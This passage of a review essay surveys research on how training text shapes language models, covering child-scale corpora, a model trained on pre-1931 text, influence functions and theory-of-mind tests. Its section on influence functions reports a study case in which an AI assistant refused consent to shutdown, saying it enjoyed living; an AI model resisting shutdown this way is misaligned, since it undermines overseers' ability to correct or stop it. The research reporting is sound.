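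Vocabulary can also have a large effect on prediction. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained 144 models, each on 100,000 words recorded around one of 16 children. The models predicted speech from their own child's home better than speech from other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word, or about 1.7 times the probability for each word. About 95% of this advantage came from words missing from the model's training text, although these made up 6% of the words tested. Such words can include names and terms that only one household uses.

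A much simpler model, which counts sequences of up to five words, produced nearly the same pattern of similarities between homes. Much of what Roland and So's model gained from novels could likewise be vocabulary and common phrases.

### Learning to hold a conversation

Dialogue might still teach something that grammar tests miss. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. They divided the conversations into groups of three consecutive turns so that the model always saw utterances in context.

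The model was then given something an adult had said and two possible replies, the child's real one and one taken at random from elsewhere. The replies were the same length, and the real one could not repeat the adult's words, so the model had to judge whether a reply made sense without relying on length or repetition.

| Test | Trained only on dialogue | Trained on BabyLM mixture |
|---|---|---|
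| Choosing the real reply | 64.3% | 58.1% |
| Grammar (Zorro) | 65.5% | 77.7% |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 56.1% | 72.2% |
| Everyday knowledge | 50.2% | 51.9% |

The model trained on dialogue was better at choosing replies but worse at grammar than the model the competition's organisers provided. The two models differed in more than their corpora, so the table does not isolate the effect of dialogue, but its results are consistent with the other experiments. Dialogue helps most with predicting dialogue, and perhaps with recognising which reply fits, but it has no general advantage as training text.

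Further training on real replies raised the score for choosing replies to 68.4%, while training on replies written by a Llama model raised it only to 64.9%. Machine-written dialogue had looked better in Feng, Goodman and Frank's tests, so the better source depends on the ability being tested. Neither experiment tested whether a model understands what a speaker believes, an ability children may develop partly through conversation.

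### Why small models may mislead

The dialogue experiments used models with fewer than 150 million parameters, and a different corpus might work best for a larger model trained on more text. Models trained on speech to children scored 7 points higher on Zorro than models trained on Wikipedia when each saw about 4 million words, but the two scored almost the same in the comparison with 29 million words. The studies prepared their text differently, so this only hints that the advantage shrinks with more text. A plausible explanation is that repetitive speech teaches the most common patterns quickly and then adds little.

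Narrow text also suits small models because their capacity is limited. TinyStories works partly because it leaves out most of the world's facts and styles. A larger model has more room for them, so leaving them out may become a disadvantage.

Some abilities do not appear at all at this scale. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) trained models on 2.8 million tokens recorded in the homes of 20 families. GPT-2 reached 67% on Zorro but only 50.1% on a test of everyday knowledge that includes social situations (guessing would score 50%). The test excluded questions containing words absent from the recordings. The BabyLM model in the previous table scored only 51.9% on a test from the same benchmark, so at this scale the test can hardly distinguish one corpus from another. GPT-2's score is therefore weak evidence that home conversation teaches nothing about everyday life.

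### A model trained on text from before 1931

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) selected training text by date instead of genre. *Introducing talkie* describes their model, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as the GPT-2 models in the dialogue experiments. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. This corpus should contain no web pages, forum threads or computer programs.

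They also trained a model of the same design on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages, using the same amount of computation. Talkie scored lower on average on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers. Modern web text therefore seems unnecessary for these basic skills.

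The most revealing test used Python, a programming language that first appeared in 1991. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of models of increasing scale, with one model in each pair trained on old text and the other on web text. Each model was given several randomly chosen Python functions as examples, then the beginning of a new function and a description of what it should do. The model had 100 attempts to complete the function, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt worked.

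This measure can make an unreliable ability look much stronger. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it within 100 attempts 9.5% of the time, and one with a 1% chance would do so 63% of the time.

In one problem that talkie solved, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the function that decodes it. If the letters are numbered from 0 for a to 25 for z, and n is a letter's number, the functions are

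encode: n → (n + 5) mod 26

decode: n → (n − 5) mod 26

"Mod 26" means taking the remainder after division by 26, so that counting past z continues from a. If a is 0, x is 23. Adding 5 gives 28, which leaves a remainder of 2, so x becomes c. To decode c, the program subtracts 5 from 2 and gets −3, which wraps around to 23, or x.

Talkie copied the encoding function and replaced the plus sign with a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. The model had to choose the right change, and it could not have learned the answer from Python programs if its corpus contained none. But a one-character change might turn up by chance in 100 attempts. The evidence would be more convincing if the model could also undo functions that work in other ways, such as one that reverses the order of the letters.

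If talkie did work out the inverse, it could have learned from old text that subtraction undoes addition. The example supplied the Python notation, so the model only had to apply a familiar relation to unfamiliar symbols. This is evidence that some reasoning used in programming can be learned from text other than code. The corpus also included scientific writing, so the result does not show that stories or ordinary prose would be enough.

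The models trained on old text still did far worse than those trained on the web. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. Their scores rose slowly but steadily with scale, so a small model's failure does not set a limit on what a model can learn from the same corpus. In Aryabumi and colleagues' experiments, the model trained without code scored zero on programming tests. Talkie's larger scale, worked examples and 100 attempts may help explain why it did better. A model can therefore write a few very simple programs from examples without having been trained on code, but there is no evidence here that it could become a useful programmer without that training.

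### Later text and scanning errors

Results like these depend on keeping later text out of the corpus. Levine and colleagues filtered documents for anachronisms, but some modern text got through. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such details can enter through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes to old books.

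The leakage was probably limited. When Levine and colleagues tested the model on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, those after 1930 were harder for it to predict, especially events of the 1950s and 1960s. Leaked text such as a footnote about Roosevelt also wouldn't teach the model Python. But because the filter sometimes failed, the absence of code is an assumption that needs checking, and searching the corpus for common programming expressions would make the result more secure.

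Scanning errors make the comparison with the web model harder to interpret. Printed text from before 1931 has to be digitised with text-recognition software, which often makes mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on the software's transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some of talkie's disadvantage therefore comes from transcription errors rather than from gaps in what people wrote before 1931.

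The conversational version of talkie is less suitable for measuring what old text contributes. Levine and colleagues first trained it on material such as etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, then used modern Claude models to judge its answers and take part in practice conversations. After reinforcement learning, the smaller version began answering in the list format common on the modern web.

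The talkie project has released the original model, its web-trained counterpart and the conversational version. Researchers could give the first two the same stories about mistaken beliefs or conflicting motives to test whether a model can learn to model characters from a corpus with old books but no internet forums.

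## Tracing a model's answers back to documents

Retraining a model on a different corpus shows only what a whole category of documents contributes. Researchers can also take a trained model and estimate how much each training document contributed to one of its answers. In principle, they could remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed, but a corpus holds far too many documents to repeat this for each one. An influence function estimates the result without retraining.

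### What an influence function estimates

The method estimates how a model's output would change if its training text contained one more copy of a particular document. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adapted it to large language models. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a number f that measures the model's answer, usually the logarithm of the probability the model gives to it.
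2. Work out how f would change if each parameter moved slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient of f, written ∇f.
3. Work out the gradient of the loss on the document z, written ∇L(z). Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.
4. Allow for the rest of the corpus, which limits how far the parameters can move before the model's other predictions get worse.

Put together, these steps give

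influence of z = −∇f(Θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, Θ)

Θ is the set of trained parameters, and the raised T means that the lists on either side are multiplied entry by entry and added up. H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the average loss for each parameter changes when any parameter moves. H is large in directions where moving the parameters would quickly make other predictions worse. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is equivalent to dividing by H, so the document has less influence in those directions.

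A document's influence is positive if an extra copy of it would make the answer more likely, and negative if it would make the answer less likely. The predicted change in f is the influence divided by N, the number of documents in the corpus.

A toy model with one parameter shows the calculation. The parameter sets the probability p that the story about Anna's key ends with "drawer" instead of "shelf". The corpus has two documents: A ends with "drawer" and B ends with "shelf". Training therefore gives p = 0.5. Let f be ln p. If the model turns its parameter into a probability in the usual way, with a logistic curve, the slope of f is 0.5, the slope of the loss is −0.5 on A and 0.5 on B, and H is 0.25:

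influence of A = −0.5 × (1/0.25) × (−0.5) = 1

influence of B = −0.5 × (1/0.25) × 0.5 = −1

With N = 2, an extra copy of A should raise ln p by 0.5, which would take p from 0.5 to 0.82. But a model trained on two copies of A and one of B would give "drawer" a probability of 0.67. The estimate for removing A is worse, at 0.30, when a model trained on B alone would give "drawer" no probability. If the corpus held 500 copies of each document, the estimate for one extra copy would be almost exact. Influence functions therefore suit tiny changes to a large corpus, but are a poor guide to the effect of removing every document of some kind.

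The Hessian is the main obstacle for a real model because it has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the table would have 49 billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues approximate the Hessian by treating the network's layers as independent and making a similar simplification within each layer, which breaks the table into much smaller pieces. They also leave out the attention layers. In tests on small networks and a model with 810 million parameters, their estimates were about as accurate as those of a much slower standard method.

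### An assistant that did not want to be shut down

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Earlier studies had used networks of up to 300 million. In one case, a person told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant replied that it did not, and that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers searched the pretraining text for passages that made this reply more likely.

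For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which the crew are leaving Hal, their ship's computer, and Hal asks them to explain why they can't stay. Another passage describes a man dying of thirst in a desert who finds a snake watching him. A search limited to text that shared distinctive words with the conversation also found a darkly comic account of chronic illness, in which someone's brain, stomach and bowels argue. For the smallest model, the top passages were about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and a coalition government in Israel. They had little in common with the conversation except words such as "continue" and "existing".

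Grosse and colleagues see a common theme in the large model's passages, a desire to go on living in the face of an ending. If they are right, a model can use what it has learned about one character's fear of death to write another character, even when the two have nothing else in common. This would be a reason to include novels in training text, though the account of illness reads more like a personal blog. However, the researchers identified the theme after seeing the passages, and it's fairly easy to find one in a few passages about people in trouble.

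More generally, they found that when a model plays a role, the most influential passages are mainly examples or descriptions of similar behaviour. They take this as a sign that the model is imitating the behaviour rather than planning. The influence scores came from four models that had only been pretrained, while the assistant that gave the reply was larger than any of them and had also been through post-training. The passages may therefore help to explain how pretraining made such a reply possible, but not why the assistant chose it over a more cooperative one.

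No single passage accounted for an answer. Few passages had an influence score above 0.1, the score at which an extra copy of the passage would raise the probability of the whole answer by about 11%. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question.

To have a noticeable influence, a passage also had to put phrases related to the question before phrases related to the answer. A text that works from a problem towards its solution should therefore help a model answer questions more than a text that begins with the solution.

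### Remembering facts and doing sums

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to test whether models reason by retrieving answers they have already seen. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the pretraining text, taking six from every batch the models had trained on.

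Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the world's tallest, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. Both also calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their working, and the researchers measured each document's influence on the whole response.

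They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01% of the sample, to see whether any contained the answer. For the mathematical questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents.

| Questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

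The most influential document for the question about the mountain was a trivia list that included that question and its answer. Some answers appeared in documents in other languages. For example, a French news report that mentions Brussels as the capital influenced the answer about Belgium's capital.

The difference would mean little if the sample contained no answers to the mathematical questions, so Ruis and colleagues also searched part of the remaining documents. For the smaller model, they found 43 documents that contained the answer to at least one step, and only 9 of them ranked in the top 0.02%. For the factual questions, 35 of the 73 documents with answers ranked that high. The evidence for the larger model is much thinner, because they found only 7 documents with the answer to a step, 4 of which ranked in the top 0.02%. Its score of 0% may therefore reflect the sample more than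 how the model reasons.

The pattern of influence across questions is better evidence that the models had learned methods. A document that made the working more likely for one slope question tended to do the same for other slope questions with different numbers. This held for three of the four combinations of model and task, and was strongest for the larger model's slope questions. It mostly did not hold for factual questions. Control questions that looked similar but required no calculation, such as "The slope of the line is −22. What is the slope of the line?", mostly didn't show it either. Similar topic and wording therefore can't fully explain the pattern, though shared formatting accounted for some of it.

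Individual documents also had less influence on mathematical responses than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the response. This suggests that the models drew on a broader range of text for mathematics. If so, influence should also have been spread more evenly across documents for mathematics than for facts, but for the larger model it was slightly more concentrated. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it. They also say the result may be noise, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to it.

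### Worked methods and code

The slope of a line through two points is the change in y divided by the change in x:

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

The slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47) is (47 − 28) / (74 − 93) = 19 / (−19) = −1. Documents that set out the method, in equations or in code, appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the slope and then the equation of the line, and another was an exam question with the slope formula as the correct answer. Both could be useful without containing the numbers in the question.

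In this example, the smaller model calculated the ratio correctly, then wrote that it would multiply by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line". That should have changed the answer to 1, but the model still wrote −1, which was correct. A model can thus learn a method from text imperfectly. Ruis and colleagues' results concern which documents make a piece of working more likely, and that working can contain errors even when the final answer is right.

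For mathematical questions, StackExchange supplied at least ten times as many of the most influential documents as its share of the training text would predict. Other sources of code supplied about twice as many as expected. StackExchange answers often combine code with explanations, so this difference is consistent with the proposal by Zhao, Fang and colleagues that explained code is more useful than code alone.

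This is weaker evidence that code helps with reasoning, because the same sources were just as prominent among the documents that made the responses less likely, and code and StackExchange also ranked highly for the control questions. Code seems to have a strong effect on this kind of response but can make it more or less likely, which may be one reason that adding and removing code has produced such mixed results.

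In all three tasks, the model only has to apply a standard method to new numbers. Ruis and colleagues also chose tasks on which the models were right at least 80% of the time. The results don't show what a model draws on when it has to find a method, combine several, or reason about something other than numbers, such as where Anna will look for her key. Documents that influenced one type of mathematical question generally did not have a similar influence on another, so the study found text that teaches particular methods but no text that supports reasoning in general.

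### Harder problems and smaller pieces of text

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) traced performance on harder problems to individual sentences and tokens as well as whole examples. They studied post-training data, so their results show what helps bring out or improve reasoning in a model that already has broad pretraining.

They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems with short solutions, and a Qwen model with 7 billion on about 17,000 problems with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning. For f, they used the average log-probability of 100 correct answers. To find the influence of a sentence, they removed it from its example and subtracted:

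influence of the sentence = influence of the whole example − influence of the example without it

If an example scored 10 with the sentence "Let me check this another way" and 7 without it, the sentence would score 3. Scoring tokens is simpler, because an example's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients.

Mathematics examples had the most influence on mathematics, and programming examples had the most influence on programming, but each also helped with the other. Difficult mathematics examples helped with both, while easy programming examples were more useful for programming than hard ones. In the long solutions, sentences that introduced another approach after a correct answer were helpful, although other researchers have dismissed them as overthinking. The most influential tokens were connecting words in mathematics and syntax tokens in code.

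To test part of this, Kou and colleagues replaced easy mathematics problems in the training data with hard ones, and hard programming problems with easy ones, then trained the Qwen model again. Its score rose from 10% to 20% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. That is about three more mathematics problems and six more programming problems. The gains support the finding about difficulty, but the test doesn't show that the influential sentences and tokens had the effects their influence scores suggest.

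### Where the estimates can fail

Other researchers have found influence functions much less reliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested them on several tasks and report that they consistently performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether training had reached a stable point. They also identify a more basic problem, which is that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour.

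Ruis and colleagues had more success when they checked the method on a small scale. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 of them and trained it again. Accuracy was 57% when they removed examples at random and 38% when they removed those the method ranked most influential, so the method can evidently find examples that affect accuracy. But this was a short final round of training, and the result may not hold for pretraining, where each document is one among billions.

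The estimate is also local, meaning it describes small changes around the finished model. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger reorganisations during training. This seriously limits its use for finding where reasoning comes from. For example, Shinnick and colleagues' stack data gave no benefit when added after pretraining, so an influence function calculated at that point would probably assign it little influence. Leaving out the attention layers makes the problem worse, because Jiang and colleagues found that much of the benefit of bracket sequences for recall was in those layers.

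Lists of the most influential documents can also miss contributions spread thinly over a corpus. Suppose 500 documents each have an influence of 0.01 on an answer, and another 10 million each have an influence of 0.00001. The 500 documents contribute 5 in total and the others contribute 100, but a researcher who reads only the top 500 will see none of the others. Ordinary prose could contribute to reasoning or character modelling in this way.

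Researchers also search only a sample of the training documents. The 2.5 billion tokens in Ruis and colleagues' sample would be about 0.04% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. They acknowledge that their models might have relied on rare documents for mathematics that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant and had similar effects on similar questions.

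### Editing documents and retraining

A stronger check is to change the documents and repeat that part of training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with two OLMo 2 models, of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose developers had released the training text in its original order along with saved copies of the models from different points in training. The researchers took three steps:

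1. They found facts that a model first answered correctly at a particular saved copy and continued to answer correctly later.
2. They searched the text the model had seen just before that point for documents that might have taught it those facts.
3. They replaced the documents with unrelated ones, went back to the previous saved copy and trained it on the altered text.

The obvious candidate sources for a fact such as "the capital city of France is Paris" are documents that mention both France and Paris. Researchers replaced these documents, which made up between 0.5% and 4.7% of the total, depending on the model and the stage of training. Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but it stayed between 31 and 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, between 17% and 44% of the total,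 the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

A model therefore seems to get much of what it needs to learn a fact from outside the recent documents that mention both names. Some of it may have come from earlier training, which the researchers did not alter. Nadkarni and colleagues also suggest that models may connect the names through a chain of other documents, much as Prystawski and colleagues describe for reasoning. If this happens with simple facts, reasoning will be even harder to trace to a short list of documents.

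Exam-style questions may have no pair of names to look for, so the researchers used search methods to find relevant documents and replaced about 1,000 for each question. In the smaller model, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 89.8% to 48.3% when they chose documents by shared keywords, and to 59.4% when they used a neural network to judge similarity. Guessing would give about 25%. A keyword search, which takes little compute, can therefore find some but not all of the documents that matter.

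They also changed "he" to "she", or the reverse, in documents that mentioned certain professions. The models then became less likely to match pronouns to professions by stereotype in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." This is the closest of their experiments to character modelling, since it concerns who a pronoun refers to. Small edits to training documents, without removing any, can change how a model interprets people in a text. A similar experiment could test Roland and So's claim that novels help a model keep track of characters, by scrambling which character each pronoun refers to while keeping the number of pronouns the same.

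Retraining avoids the approximations of an influence function, but its cost limits researchers to repeating short stretches of training. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, all near the start of pretraining, so their results may not hold for a finished model. Repeated runs on identical text gave slightly different results, so they had to average several. They tested facts and gender bias, not reasoning. A direct test of the claim about slopes would require removing the worked methods from a large part of a corpus, retraining the model and checking whether it could still calculate slopes. Ruis and colleagues mention a version of this for future work, but note that it would be extremely expensive.

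### Tracing beliefs and actions

The traced answers were mainly facts, calculations and programs. The reply about being shut down comes closest to character modelling, because the model had to write a character with a wish and reasons for it. But the model did not have to work out what anyone else believed. The reply also shows little about agency, since the assistant had no sequence of actions to choose.

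Researchers could apply the same methods to theory of mind. They could measure how each document changes the odds of "drawer" against "shelf" in the story about Anna's key, then repeat this for a version where Anna watches Tom move the key. If a document raises the odds of "drawer" only when Anna is absent, and does the same in other stories about mistaken beliefs, it has probably contributed more than familiar wording. For agency, they could trace the command a model chooses after an error message. The most influential documents might be records of people diagnosing similar faults, or just pages containing the same command.

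## Tests of whether text alone teaches a model about minds

Researchers usually test whether a model can follow what characters believe by asking it questions about short stories. Many of the stories are adapted from tests that psychologists devised for children in the 1980s.

### A book in a box

A false-belief task describes a change that one character doesn't know about, then asks what that character thinks or will do. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote new stories for such tasks so that they could not have been in GPT-3's training data. In one, Sean puts his book in a box and takes a sweater from a basket. Anna comes in, and while Sean is in the kitchen, she moves the book to the basket. Sean returns and wants to read. The story ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the ...", and the right completion is "box".

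In a matching true-belief version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen, so the right answer is the basket. The test needs both versions because a model that always named the first hiding place would get every false-belief story right. It would get the true-belief stories wrong, though, and score 50% overall.

Passing both versions shows that a model's predictions depend on whether the character saw the move, but not why they do. The model might represent what Sean knows, or it might have learned that people in stories look in the old place after a phrase such as "while he is away". That rule would give the wrong answer if Anna phoned Sean to tell him the book had been moved. Separating these explanations requires stories in which characters find things out in many different ways.

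### A measure of what language can supply

Trott and colleagues asked how much of the human ability to reason about other minds could come from exposure to language. GPT-3 learned from text, without a body, companions or any built-in notion of other people, so its score gives some indication of what text alone can teach.

The researchers turned 12 storylines into 192 stories. They varied whether the character saw the move, which place the story mentioned first and which it mentioned last. They also varied whether the final sentence stated a belief or described an action, such as going to get the book. For each story, they compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two places:

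log-odds = ln P(starting place) − ln P(final place)

If the model gave "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log-odds of "box" over "basket" would be 1.10. Any positive value counts as answering "box". GPT-3 was right on 74.5% of the stories. Human participants each read one story and filled in the last word, and 82.7% answered correctly.

Trott and colleagues then predicted people's answers from the model's log-odds, the wording of the final sentence and the order of the places. Adding whether the character saw the move improved the predictions considerably, because people's answers changed much more than GPT-3's did between the two versions. GPT-3 had therefore not captured everything that influenced people. The researchers conclude that exposure to language explains part of the human ability and that people also rely on something else, perhaps innate capacities or social experience.

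The gap between people and GPT-3 depends on which participants are included. The researchers recruited 1,156 people online and kept 613, mostly by dropping those who gave wrong answers about where the object had really been. If they had dropped only the answers that named neither of the two possible locations, people would have scored 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. The stricter rule seems reasonable, since most of the wrong answers about the object named neither location, which suggests that those participants weren't paying attention.

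A more serious difficulty is that this version of GPT-3 had also been trained to follow instructions. When models had to produce the missing word freely, it scored 73.4%, while the largest version without this extra training scored 60.4%. Pretraining text may therefore contribute less than the main result suggests, or the extra training may have brought out an ability the model already had.

### The same stories with open models

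A later study makes the second explanation more plausible. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same stories to 41 open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. Fourteen models' answers changed reliably depending on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was only 56.4%, but the best models again reached 74.5%. These were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, including one without post-training.

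A model trained only to predict text can therefore do about as well as the instruction-trained GPT-3, although OLMo 2's developers added specialised text late in training. Some of the newer models may also have been trained on the stories, which had been available since the first study. Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor post-training made a clear difference. None of the models fully accounted for the human answers.

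In the 2026 study, both people and models were also more likely to expect a mistake when the final sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". Text seems to explain this effect, because writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are uncertain or wrong, and a model could learn that association. The effect in people fell in the middle of the range for models. Whether John saw the book being moved affected people's answers more than those of any model, so text did not bring these models up to human level at tracking who saw what.

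### Failures on altered stories

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) had found larger gaps in GPT-3 models without relying on the extra training. The best score on SocialIQa, a set of three-choice questions about everyday situations, was 55%, more than 30 points below the human score. The model often mixed up the people in a question. In one question, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracey's children. Asked what Tracey will want to do next, GPT-3 chose saving for a holiday, which makes more sense for Aubrey.

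On ToMi, a set of stories in which characters move objects, GPT-3 answered 90% to 100% of the factual questions correctly but at most 60% of the questions about what characters thought. Guessing would give 50%. Sap and colleagues speculate that the kinds of text in a training corpus limit what a model can learn about social life, but they did not test this by training models on different text.

A few months later, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took two of Kosinski's stories and made small changes that removed the character's false belief. In the first, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the second, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. The table gives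 the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong belief after each change.

| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of inside them | 97% |
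| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. He compares GPT-3.5 to a machine that gets a hundred simple multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261, and so has evidently not learned to multiply. The stories are stronger evidence than the multiplication example, because a transparent bag should make Sam's belief easier to work out, whereas 213 × 261 is harder than the simple multiplications.

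Still, Ullman tested only a few wordings, and small formatting changes can alter the answer. In the transparent-bag prompt about what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%, but an accidental extra space before one sentence put chocolate ahead. He also reports no human answers to the altered stories, so there is no figure to compare with the 82.7% in Trott and colleagues' first experiment.

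In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story step by step to find out which inference models were missing. Their results suggest that models often did badly because they didn't infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Writers rarely spell out anything so obvious. If this missing inference explains the failures, the models lacked a piece of everyday knowledge, and may have reasoned correctly about the person's belief once they had that knowledge.

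### Reasoning models and unfamiliar stories

Later models did much better on the standard tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do, according to a study that *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, though it still failed some reworded versions. The next improvement came from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer.

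De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four of these: Claude, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and Grok-3-mini. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. All of them answered every question about the standard stories correctly, except Grok-3-mini, which made one mistake when asked what one character thinks another believes.

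The researchers then wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's changes, with two questions for each, because the models might have trained on the originals. The table gives separate results for the two changes that were hardest for the models, in which an object sits in a transparent container or on top of one. A perfect score is 1, and a model could get half marks by correcting itself when asked to explain.

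| Model | Five other changes | Object in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 1.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 0.70 | 0 |

In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". With reasoning off, Claude said Jake would believe his own label, then changed its answer when asked why. De Haan and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability and that reasoning made it more reliable. The rise in score from 0.70 without reasoning to 1.00 with it supports their inference, though it comes from only ten questions.

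They suggest that the models failed on the other two changes because people solve them by picturing the scene. Another possibility, based on Claude's working, is that the model had learned about the test itself and applied the usual answer where it didn't fit. In one story, a flower that Adu left on a chest is now on a suitcase, where he could see it as soon as he came in. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

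Scores on reworded ToMi stories show a similar pattern. De Haan and colleagues report other researchers' results, in which OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, an older model, answered 38.5% of the false-belief questions correctly and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. A model that always answered as if the character were mistaken would score very well on a test with only false-belief questions.

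In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) avoided familiar plots by using a program to generate random stories. The characters walk between rooms and see only what happens in the room they are in. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on a standard story with five events. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and DeepSeek R1 scored 87%.

The researchers also generated stories of 100 events and asked questions such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" For comparison, they asked factual questions with the same answers, such as where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models all did much worse on the questions about beliefs. GPT-5.4 was only about 9 points better than GPT-4. Twelve students averaged 96% on questions about the generated stories.

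Some of this gap may come from difficulties other than reasoning about minds. The factual question specifies the relevant event, but to answer the question about beliefs, the model must find that event among a hundred. In related experiments, GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, and R1 often ran out of space working through the story. Even so, the results show that near-perfect scores on the standard task overstate how well these models follow beliefs in an unfamiliar story. None of these studies includes the strongest models available in autumn 2026.

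### What a pass leaves open

A model that passes a false-belief task could have learned to do so from novels, where characters often misunderstand each other. It could also have learned from advice forums, or from psychology papers that describe the task and give the answer. The score would be the same in each case, so we can't use it to tell which text taught the model. Training on novels improved Roland and So's model on pronouns, but that result doesn't tell us whether novels teach a model about beliefs, because the pronoun tests didn't cover them.

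Newer models are also a poorer measure of what text prediction alone can teach. Reasoning models have been trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of the OLMo 2 model that had no post-training. Whether passing would mean that a model has a mind of its own is a separate question.

In their first study, Trott and colleagues propose comparing models trained on different corpora, for example mostly dialogue or mostly essays. Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, would be especially useful for this because its training text should not include descriptions of the false-belief task, which dates from 1983.

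### Learning from stories in childhood

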